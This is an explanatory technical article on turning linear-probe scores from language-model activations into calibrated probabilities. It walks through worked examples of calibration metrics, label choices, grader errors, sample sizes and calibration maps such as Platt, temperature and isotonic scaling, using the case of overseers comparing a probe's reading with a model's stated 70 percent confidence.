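# Turning probe readings into probabilities that can be compared with an AI's stated confidence

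## Probe scores, stated confidence and calibration

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and returns a score, for example of how likely the model's answer is to be right. Researchers have used probes for about a decade to find out what information a neural network carries at each stage of its computation. Developers now also run them on commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that screen requests to Google's Gemini for attempted cyberattacks. For screening, a score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, which is less demanding than being accurate as a probability.

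Suppose an AI answers a question and writes that it is 70 percent sure. Its overseers run a probe on its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the answer, and the probe returns 0.88. They can't yet subtract one number from the other and conclude that the AI has understated its confidence, because the 0.88 may not work as a probability, and the stated 70 percent may not either.

### From activations to a probe score

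A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation for every token position. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses typical notation, writing the activation as h with one index for the layer and another for the position. The model's design fixes the length of the vector, which is 4,096 numbers for the Llama models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026). A model with 32 layers that reads a 100-token prompt therefore computes 3,200 activations before it generates any output.

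Most probes use very few of a model's activations. Many use only those at the last token of the prompt, because in a model that reads from left to right, only that position's activations can reflect the whole prompt. For models that reason in writing before they answer, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use the activations at the last token before the answer begins. Other probes average the activations over many positions.

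Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version, which is still the usual one. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = w·h + b

The result z is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function then maps it to a value between 0 and 1:

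σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In a simplified example, an activation has three numbers instead of 4,096, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and a probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.3, 0.4) and bias b = −0.1. Multiplying each activation value by its weight gives 1.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2.1. Adding the bias gives a logit of 2.0, and σ(2.0) is 0.88. A logit of 0 would have given 0.50, and a logit of −2.0, 0.12.

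To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from many answers, labels each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and uses an optimiser to adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the language model itself.

The sigmoid converts any number to a score between 0 and 1, whether or not that number is related to correctness. So answers that score 0.88 won't necessarily be right 88 percent of the time.

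Training pulls the score towards real frequencies. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, is lowest on average when the outputs equal the true probabilities. The same is true of the squared-error objective that *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses for its probes. A raw score can therefore be nearly calibrated, but ordinary training choices also change its scale.

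One of these is the penalty on large weights. A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on only 2,000 labelled answers, can often separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Once it does, doubling every weight and the bias lowers the training loss further, because every score moves closer to its label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the same mechanism in full-sized networks, where confidence keeps growing after the network has learned to classify its training examples. Researchers keep the weights small by adding a penalty to the loss, as in the logistic probe of *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). Researchers tune the strength of that penalty, and their choice partly determines the size of the logits and therefore how far the scores are from 0.5.

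Class balancing can also distort probe scores. When most answers are right, a probe can do well in training by scoring everything high, so researchers often give the rarer class extra weight. Gulati and Wunder (2026) do this in *Auditing the Judge*, and they don't report calibration figures for their probes because balancing shifts the output scale. If a probe's scores are calibrated for an artificial population where half the answers are correct, a score of 0.88 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. The same activation and probe weights still produce a score of 0.88 in a real population where only one answer in ten is correct, but the odds fall by a factor of nine, to about 0.8 to 1, and the probability is 45 percent. Where nine answers in ten are correct, the odds rise by the same factor and the probability is above 98 percent.

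### How the stated 70 percent comes about

A model generates its stated confidence token by token, like the rest of its reply. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. The models that Xi and colleagues study write a whole number from 1 to 100 after their answer. The model does not have to base this number on how often it has been right before. It may write 70 because the evidence is mixed, or because people tend to write numbers like 70 in similar contexts.

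Stated confidence is easy to confuse with token probability. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products just because they have more tokens, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

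Either figure measures how likely the model is to write those particular words, not whether they are true. A model might split nearly all its probability between "New York", "New York City" and "NYC", and each wording would then get a low score even though all three give the same answer. Kim and Kang therefore warn that a token score isn't necessarily the probability of being correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call token probabilities and stated confidence "not interchangeable", and ask anyone who reports calibration to say which they tested.

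The stated number has token probabilities of its own, which makes the confusion worse. Suppose the model has written "0." and now gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.6, the digit 8 a probability of 0.3 and the digit 9 a probability of 0.1. It will most likely write 0.7. The 0.6 is the chance that it writes a 7, and doesn't directly measure the chance that its answer is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the digits, counting each digit as the middle of its interval (7 as 0.75, and so on), which gives 0.80 here. So a reader of the text sees 70 percent, while someone with access to the token probabilities can compute 80 percent from the same reply.

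Gulati and Wunder use another token probability. They show the model a finished answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of the YES tokens by the combined probability of the YES and NO tokens. With 0.60 on YES and 0.20 on NO, the result is 0.75. This is closer to a judgement of correctness than the probability of the answer's wording is, but it is still the chance of writing a particular word. Stated confidence here always means the number the model writes in its text.

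### Calibration and ranking in ten predictions

Judging whether a number between 0 and 1 can be treated as a probability requires many cases. Predictions are calibrated when their scores match how often they are correct. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions at 0.8 should be correct. A single answer with a score of 0.88 can't show that the score was off, whether the answer is right or wrong.

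The ten predictions below are invented. Each row gives the probe's logit and score for one answer by a model, along with the outcome. The last column gives the score after multiplying the logit by three.

| Answer | Logit | Score | Right? | Score with logit × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.75 | yes | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.75 | yes | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.75 | yes | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.75 | no | 0.96 |
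| 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | yes | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | no | 0.50 |
| 7 | −1.10 | 0.25 | yes | 0.04 |
| 8 | −1.10 | 0.25 | no | 0.04 |
| 9 | −1.10 | 0.25 | no | 0.04 |
| 10 | −1.10 | 0.25 | no | 0.04 |

The original scores exactly match the share of right answers at each score. Three of the four answers at 0.75 are right, as are one of the two at 0.50 and one of the four at 0.25. A reliability diagram sorts the predictions into bins by score and plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Here all three points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high.

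Ten cases are far too few for a real test. Even if the true frequency at 0.75 were exactly 75 percent, exactly three of four answers would be right only about 42 percent of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

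ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |share right − average score|

All three gaps are zero in the example, so the ECE is 0. However, half of the ten answers are right, so a probe that returned 0.50 every time would also have an ECE of 0. That probe wouldn't help the overseers decide which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that predicting the overall accuracy for every case drives the ECE towards zero.

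The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with a right answer coded 1 and a wrong one coded 0. A right answer at 0.75 adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the total before averaging, and a wrong answer at 0.75 adds 0.5625. The average over the ten predictions is 0.20, while the probe that always returns 0.50 gets 0.25, which is worse. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) explain in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that the ECE measures only how well predictions agree with frequencies, whereas the Brier score also reflects how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

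Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts and illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain. His version adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting one half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*, gave this interpretation for medical diagnosis, with patients in place of answers. The ten predictions contain five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 possible pairs. The right answer scores higher in 15 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer scores higher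 in 3. AUROC is therefore (15 + 3.5) / 25, or 0.74. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Multiplying every logit by three preserves the order of every pair and leaves every tie a tie, so AUROC is still 0.74. As Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) state in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no rescaling that preserves the order can change it.

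But the probe is no longer calibrated. The answers that used to score 0.75 now score 0.96, and still only three in four are right. Those at the bottom score 0.04, and one in four is right. On the reliability diagram, the upper point has moved right and lies well below the diagonal, and the lower point has moved left and lies well above it. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.17. The Brier score rises from 0.20 to 0.24, mostly because the wrong answer at 0.96 and the right answer at 0.04 now each have a squared error of 0.93. A score of 0.24 is hardly better than the 0.25 of the probe that always returns 0.50.

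The ECE can fail to show even this damage if the bins are badly chosen. If all ten tripled predictions go into a single bin, the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.50, so the ECE is back at 0. Milder versions of this problem are common, and Radharapu and colleagues list sensitivity to bin size as a known weakness of the measure.

So a high AUROC, the figure that papers on probes most often lead with, doesn't justify comparing the probe's 0.88 with the stated 70 percent. The AUROC would be the same if the score for that answer were 0.9975 (a logit of 6). Dividing the logits by three corrects the invented example. With a real probe, nobody knows beforehand what the factor is or whether a single factor is enough, and estimating a correction (a calibration map) requires more answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Even a successful correction leaves open whose probability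 the result is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that calibrating a probe does not by itself make its output the model's own degree of belief.

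## What the probability refers to and where the labels come from

The labels used to correct a probe's scores determine what the resulting number is a probability of. Researchers have trained probes on at least five kinds of label, and they tend to call the output "confidence" whichever kind they used.

### Five labels for one question

Suppose a model is asked "Which planet has the shortest day?" The right answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours. Over ten attempts, the model answers Jupiter six times, Saturn three times and Neptune once. In the reply its overseers are reading, it answered Saturn and wrote that it was 70 percent sure. The table gives each label's value in this example and what a score of 0.70 would mean from a perfectly calibrated probe for that label.

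| Label | Value here | Meaning of a calibrated 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement "Saturn has the shortest day" | 0 | 70 percent of statements with this score are true, whoever wrote them |
| Correctness of the model's answer | 0 | 70 percent of the model's own answers with this score are right |
| Share of right answers over repeated attempts | 0.6 | On questions with this score, 70 percent of the model's attempts are right |
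| Agreement among attempts | 1 (more than the median question) | 70 percent of questions with this score get more consistent answers than the median question |
| Correctness of a judge's verdict | 1 (the judge preferred Jupiter) | 70 percent of the judge's verdicts with this score are right |

The overseers take the stated 70 percent to mean the probability that the model's answer is correct, so the probe's probability is comparable only if it also refers to correctness. Some prompts, like Kim and Kang's, ask for this probability explicitly, but others are vaguer. For example, Xi and colleagues' prompt for one of their models asks it to think about "how confident you are (score 1-100)" without saying what the confidence is in.

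A probe's probability can also refer to the truth of statements the model did not write. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each supplied with correct and incorrect answers. The model is fed these answers, and the probe is trained to tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Because the answers are paired, half of them are true by design, which shifts the probe's probabilities as class balancing does. If only the base rate differed, a calibrated 0.70 here would correspond to 87 percent for a model whose own answers are right 73.5 percent of the time.

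Agreement among attempts has a standard measure, semantic entropy. A researcher groups the sampled answers by meaning, computes the share p of the answers in each group, and adds up:

H = −Σ p log p

With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) then applies a threshold to turn the entropy into a yes-or-no label. Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold at the median entropy for each combination of model and task, so about half of the questions count as consistent no matter how much the model's answers vary.

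This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the model had answered Saturn six times and Jupiter three times, the entropy would still be 0.90, but the share of right answers would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Cho and colleagues report that probes trained on entropy fail to separate correct from incorrect answers in their data, as one would expect where models repeat popular misconceptions. Agreement can still be a useful clue to correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that probes trained on correctness detected errors better on familiar tasks, but probes trained on entropy did better on unseen ones.

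A judge is a model that evaluates other models' responses, usually by choosing the better of two. Radharapu and colleagues label each verdict by whether it was accurate, but the standard for accuracy differs between their two datasets. In one, a verdict is accurate if it picks the response that an answer key marks as correct, and in the other, if it picks the response that a human preferred. A probability of 0.70 can therefore be the chance of agreeing with a mathematics answer key or with a person's preference. In the planet example, a high score for the judge's verdict would be evidence against the answer Saturn.

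A researcher can also mix these labels by training a probe on agreement and then fitting the calibration map to correctness. The final probability then refers to correctness, because the labels used to fit the map set the scale.

### One answer or every attempt at the question

In the planet example, the model's answer is wrong, but the model gets the question right 60 percent of the time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these two targets in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Response calibration compares confidence with whether one sampled answer is correct. Capability calibration compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy, the share of right answers it would give over unlimited attempts at the same question.

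A probe's average squared error against the actual outcomes exceeds its average squared error against expected accuracy by exactly the variance of the outcomes. Suppose the AI answers the planet question correctly in 60% of attempts, and the probe returns 0.60 every time. Its squared error against the outcome is 0.16 when the answer is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, also 0.24, so the error against expected accuracy is 0. The probe therefore estimates expected accuracy perfectly, but its error against the outcomes is hardly better than the 0.25 of a probe that always returns 0.50.

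A single marked answer is a noisy measurement of what a model can do. Yang and colleagues predicted how likely Qwen3-8B was to solve each problem in a mathematics set at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on the mark of one answer had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe trained on expected accuracy.

What the probability refers to also depends on where the probe reads. At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't generated anything yet, so the activation is the same for all ten attempts and the probe must give them all the same score. Six attempts are labeled 1 and four are labeled 0, so the score that fits them best is 0.60. A probe at this position can only give a question-level number, even if each training label describes a single answer. A probe that reads after the answer could in principle give the Jupiter replies a high score and the Saturn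 replies a low one.

The probe of Xi and colleagues lies between these cases. They study two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and Ministral-3-8B from Mistral, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The probe is a logistic regression that reads layer 24 of 40 in Qwen and layer 20 of 34 in Ministral just before the answer. They trained it on the models' answers to questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. The training data included 9,987 answers from Qwen, of which 73.5 percent were right, and 9,743 from Ministral, of which 66.5 percent were right. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers against the reference answers. Xi and colleagues wanted to use the probe's scores to teach the models to state their confidence more accurately, which only makes sense if the scores are already good probabilities.

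Xi and colleagues label single answers, and by this point the chain of thought has often settled what the answer will be. Even so, the probe mostly measures how well the model handles the question. On TriviaQA, Qwen's probe has an AUROC of 0.948 over all answers, but this fell to 0.743 when they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question. Over all four of their test sets, the within-question AUROC was 0.650. Counting how often the model gave each answer did about as well, at 0.637. So a probe output of 0.88 for the Saturn reply is better evidence that the model tends to get such questions right than that Saturn is right.

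Xi and colleagues also tested how well the probe estimates the share of right answers to a question. They split the 20 graded answers to each training question into halves and computed two estimates from the first half, the share of right answers and the mean probe score. They then compared each estimate with the share of right answers in the second half and subtracted the error due to the second half's small size.

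With one answer per question from Qwen, the share of answers graded right had a root-mean-square error of 0.239, and the mean probe score had an error of 0.229. With ten answers, the errors were 0.077 and 0.187. The error of the graded share shrank almost exactly as random noise should, since 0.239 divided by the square root of ten is 0.076. The probe's error shrank little, so most of it is a consistent bias for each question. Part of this bias is that probe scores are compressed towards the middle. The graded share was at least 0.95 for 57.5 percent of questions, but the mean probe score was that high for only 41.6 percent.

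Someone who has an answer key and can make ten attempts should therefore count the right answers instead of using a probe. The probe is more useful when there is one attempt and no key, because it then does about as well as grading that one answer would. The accuracy also depends on the sampling settings. Xi and colleagues generated these 20 answers at a temperature of 1.5, which makes a model's choices more random than the 0.6 they used for testing.

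On multiple-choice questions, both kinds of correctness include lucky guesses. A model that can answer 60 percent of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, will be right 70 percent of the time. A stated confidence of 70 percent is correct if the prompt is for the probability of being right, but too high if the prompt is for the probability of being right without guessing.

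Even a well-chosen label doesn't control which information in the activation the probe relies on. Right answers are usually also answers that the model would endorse, so a probe trained to detect one may detect the other. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether they believed their own answers and collected cases where endorsement and correctness conflicted. Lu then computed the direction in activation space that separates right from wrong answers in one subject (mathematics or films) and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu selected these conflicts deliberately and doesn't estimate how common they are, but they show how a probe could be calibrated on average and still give badly wrong probabilities when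 a model misjudges its own answers.

### Errors in the labels

Graders make mistakes, and these change the probability scale in a predictable way. Suppose a grader marks a share e of right answers as wrong, and the same share of wrong answers as right. If a share p of the answers is truly right, the share marked right consists of the right answers that the grader accepts plus the wrong answers that it lets through:

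p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the grader mislabels correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, e = 0.1, a true 70 percent appears as 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 66 percent. A true 95 percent appears as 86, and a true 5 percent as 14. A probe fitted to these labels will learn the compressed scale, and a test that uses the same grader won't reveal the error. A correct stated confidence of 70 percent would then look four points too high. If e is known, subtracting it from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e gives the true share.

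In practice, grading errors can fall mostly in one direction. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatically graded outputs, and they agreed with the automatic grade on 195. The other five were correct mathematics answers marked wrong because of their formatting, and only about 50 of the outputs went through the grader that made these errors. That grader therefore marked at least 10 percent of the correct answers in its group wrong, so a true rate of 70 percent correct would appear as 63 percent or less. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) has errors in the same direction. Some correct answers are labeled incorrect in its stored data, and both the probes and the reported results depend on those labels.

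The grader used by Xi and colleagues seems much better. In their check of 200 outputs, it was right on 198 of the 199 that could be graded. An error rate of 0.5 percent would change a probability of 70 percent only to 69.8 percent. But the formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every probe score. Xi and colleagues warn that the grader and the probe may fail on the same cases, such as obscure names, and a low average error rate can't rule that out.

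### How many labels a probability needs

Even perfect labels leave sampling error. If n independent answers have scores near 0.70 and the true frequency is p, the observed share of right answers will fall within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p in 95 percent of samples. For p = 0.7 this gives:

| Labels near 0.70 | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 |
| 50 | ±13 |
| 400 | ±4.5 |
| 8,000 | ±1 |

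Fifty labels are too few to tell whether a score of 0.70 means 60 percent or 80 percent. Ranking examples takes far fewer labels than setting the probability does. Cho and colleagues reached 90 percent of their full-data AUROC on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 25 labelled examples in total.

The counts in the table are for labels near one score. If scores were spread evenly over ten bins, 400 labels per bin would require 4,000 in total. Real scores bunch at the ends, so filling the middle bins would take more. Several answers to one question also provide less information than answers to several questions. If a model gives the same answer to a question ten times, labeling all ten provides no more information than labeling one.

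Small samples also make a well-calibrated probe look worse calibrated than it is. Over all 10,000 TriviaQA test answers, Qwen's probe had an ECE of 0.015. When Xi and colleagues drew ten samples of 500 from the same pool, the ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053.

### Probes trained without labels

Methods that need no labels avoid this problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known one, contrast-consistent search, which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

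The method takes a set of yes-no questions and writes each in two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It computes an activation for each version, and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

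(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second rules out a probe that returns 0.5 for everything. Across five models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were 71.2 percent accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2 percent accurate after a correction for bias towards one option, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7 percent accurate.

The loss stays the same if the two scores in every pair are swapped, so it doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues evaluated both readings and reported the better one, which requires labels, although they describe a way to avoid needing labels in principle by using compound statements. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reverses the probe if its AUROC on labelled validation data is below 0.5. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge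 discovery* (2023) also uses accuracy against labels to choose the direction.

A few labels are enough to fix the direction, but fixing the scale is harder because the loss contains no outcomes. Scores of 0.70 and 0.30 are consistent but still have a loss of 0.09, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes scores towards 0 and 1 even for questions where 70 percent would be right. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that in the linear case, only the size of the weights affects how confident the probe is. That size depends on when the optimiser stops, not on how often the statements are true.

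Subtracting the averages also removes information about the base rate. Afterwards, the average logit equals the probe's bias for both the "Yes" and the "No" versions. The two scores in a pair add up to 1 only if their logits are opposites, so the bias has to be close to zero. The average logit is then about zero whether "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions or to nine in ten.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the two terms of the loss as measures of incoherence and indecisiveness, and extends the first to larger sets of related claims. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" should add up to the probability of "rainy". Such constraints may well help to find a better probe, but they don't produce calibration, which has to be checked against recorded outcomes. A forecaster who gives rain 70 percent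 and no rain 30 percent every day is coherent, but badly calibrated in a place where it rains one day in five.

### Claims that nobody can grade

Some claims have no true-or-false label to record when they are made. Forecasts are the mildest case, because their labels arrive later. A long report that mixes true and false sentences has no single label, though a grader could score the share of its claims that are true. Xi and colleagues suggest graded factuality as the next step for their method. They limit their results to short, checkable answers because training a probe requires stable labels for each answer, which long-form and subjective tasks don't provide. Claims like "This policy was unjust" and "the second poem is better" are even harder to label, because competent graders may never agree.

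A researcher can replace correctness with something countable, such as whether most people in a panel agree with the claim. The fitted probability is then the probability that most of the panel agrees. This may be close enough to what a user wants for the poem, but probably not for the policy, since a majority can be wrong about justice.

Another option is to fit the map on trivia or mathematics and apply it unchanged to these claims. This assumes that a score of 0.88 corresponds to the same probability in both domains. Xi and colleagues found that their probe's scale didn't carry over even from trivia to mathematics, and they could detect this only because the mathematics questions had known answers.

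## Fitting a map from probe score to probability

To fit a calibration map, a researcher collects answers already labeled right or wrong, records the probe's score for each one, and works out how often answers with a given score are right. Methods differ in how much they assume about the relation between score and frequency, from a particular curve to almost nothing, and those that assume less need more labels.

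### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, multiplies the probe's logit z by one number, adds another, and applies the sigmoid:

p = σ(az + b)

The researcher chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the calibration set, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

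*Pinocchio* (2026) describes this map as a logistic regression with a single input. It works on stated confidence as well as on probe scores. When the fit minimizes the loss, the average fitted probability equals the share of right answers in the calibration set, so the map removes any overall bias.

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.15. The overseers' probe returned a logit of 2.0, which is a raw score of 0.88. The map turns the logit into 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.15 = 0.85, and σ(0.85) is 0.70. This matches the stated 70 percent, so the original 18-point gap came entirely from the probe's scale. For other answers, the map changes the score at a logit of 0 from 0.50 to 0.46, and at a logit of −2.0 from 0.12 to 0.24.

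The map's input should be the probe's logit. If a researcher uses the score between 0 and 1 instead, the map can only output values between σ(b) and σ(a + b), and no choice of a and b leaves an already calibrated probe unchanged.

With few labels, every right answer may happen to score above every wrong one, and then a steeper slope always fits better. Platt's method guards against this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that, for a calibration set with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, would use 51/52 (0.98) in place of 1 and 1/52 (0.02) in place of 0.

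Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T, the temperature:

p = σ(z / T)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this is Platt scaling with b = 0. With T = 2, the overseers' logit of 2.0 becomes 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. Temperature scaling can't move a score of 0.5, so it can't correct a probe whose scores are consistently too high, which class balancing can cause. It works well when only the size of the logits is wrong. Guo and colleagues found that it matched or beat more complex methods on a wide range of image and text classifiers.

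Beta calibration adds a third number. It computes the log of the odds from the score s = σ(z) as

a log s − b log(1 − s) + c

If a and b are equal, this map is the same as Platt scaling. If they differ, it can correct high scores more strongly than low ones. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies all three methods to the confidence of Llama-3.3-70B and notes that they do not change the model's answers, so its accuracy stays the same. As long as the slopes are positive, the maps also preserve the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC.

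### Why the Platt curve is often a good guess

Platt scaling assumes that the log of the odds of being right is a straight line in the probe's logit. This is exactly true in one simple case. Suppose the logits of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, the logits of wrong answers follow one with mean μ₀, and both have the same standard deviation s. Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with logit z is right equal the odds from the base rate times the ratio of the two curves' heights at z:

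p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × exp(−(z − μ₁)² / 2s²) / exp(−(z − μ₀)² / 2s²)

After taking logs, the z² terms cancel because the standard deviations are equal:

log(p / (1 − p)) = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / s²] z + log(π / (1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / 2s²

The factor multiplying z is the slope a, and the remaining terms make up the constant b. The overseers' map matches a probe whose logits average 1.3 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group and a base rate of one half. The slope is then 2/4, or 0.5, and the constant is 0 − (1.69 − 0.49)/8, or −0.15.

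The constant b includes the base rate, so the map holds only for the mix of right and wrong answers in its calibration set. If four in five answers were right and the two curves stayed the same, b would be 1.24 and the same logit of 2.0 would map to a probability of 90 percent.

Normal curves are plausible for a probe, because its logit is a sum of thousands of small products, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. It is less certain that the logits of right and wrong answers are equally spread. If those of wrong answers vary more, a z² term remains and the curve bends down at the top, so an extremely high score indicates a lower probability of being right than a moderately high one. Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, found existing maps too rigid for the variety of scores that recommender systems produce, and proposed maps based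 on normal and gamma distributions.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning assumes no curve. The researcher sorts the calibration answers into bins by score and gives each new answer the share of right answers in its bin. If 60 calibration answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and 42 of them were right, the overseers' score of 0.88 becomes a probability of 0.70. With 60 labels, that estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so a higher bin can easily end up with a lower probability than the bin below it. Binning also gives all answers in a bin the same probability, which discards any information in their order.

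Isotonic regression rules out such reversals. It finds the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The usual algorithm puts the labels in order of score. Whenever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two and replaces them with their average, and it repeats this until no reversals remain. Here is an invented example with six answers:

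| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer at 0.30 comes before two wrong ones, so the algorithm merges the three into a step at one third. The data determine where the steps fall, and as *Pinocchio* notes, the method can correct distortions that aren't sigmoid-shaped. But two right answers at the top were enough to produce a fitted probability of 1. If the overseers used this map, their 0.88 would become a probability of 1. If the answer then proved wrong, the squared error would be 1, the worst possible, and the log loss would be infinite.

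### Training the probe on the Brier score

Another option is to train the probe so that its output is a probability from the start. Radharapu and colleagues use the Brier score as the training loss:

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)²

where ŷ is the probe's output and y is the label. This loss treats confident errors differently from cross-entropy. If a probe gives 0.01 to an answer that the grader marked right, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6 and the squared error is 0.98. For outputs between 0 and 1, the squared error can never exceed 1, so a few wrongly graded answers have less influence on the probe.

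Neither loss prevents the overconfidence that comes from fitting the training answers perfectly.

### Few labels and thousands of weights

When a probe has thousands of weights but is trained on only a few hundred labels, the direction it learns reflects both real differences between right and wrong answers and accidents of the sample. On new answers, the accidental part only adds noise to the logit. The logits stay larger than the information in them justifies, so the probe is overconfident.

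Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, worked out how much to correct for this. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that a true set of weights generates the labels. The correction then depends on the angle θ between the probe's weights and the true weights. In a simplified version, let u be the probe's logit divided by its standard deviation, and let k be the standard deviation of the true logits. The true logit of a new answer is then k cos θ × u on average, with noise of standard deviation k sin θ around it. The calibrated probability averages the sigmoid over that noise, where Z is a standard normal variable:

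p = E[σ(k cos θ × u + k sin θ × Z)]

For example, suppose the angle is 60 degrees, the true logits have a standard deviation of 2, and the probe's logits have a standard deviation of 4. The probe gives a new answer a logit of 4, which is a raw score of 0.98. The answer's true logit is 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so the calibrated probability is about 0.66. At 90 degrees, the probe's output carries no information about the true logit, and the formula returns the base rate for every answer.

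Li and Sur call this method angular calibration. They prove that its output is calibrated when the numbers of labels and inputs are both large and of similar size. They also prove that no other function of the probe's logit comes closer to the true probabilities, measured by either squared error or the divergence that corresponds to log loss. But the method requires an estimate of the angle, and their estimator was unstable on real data.

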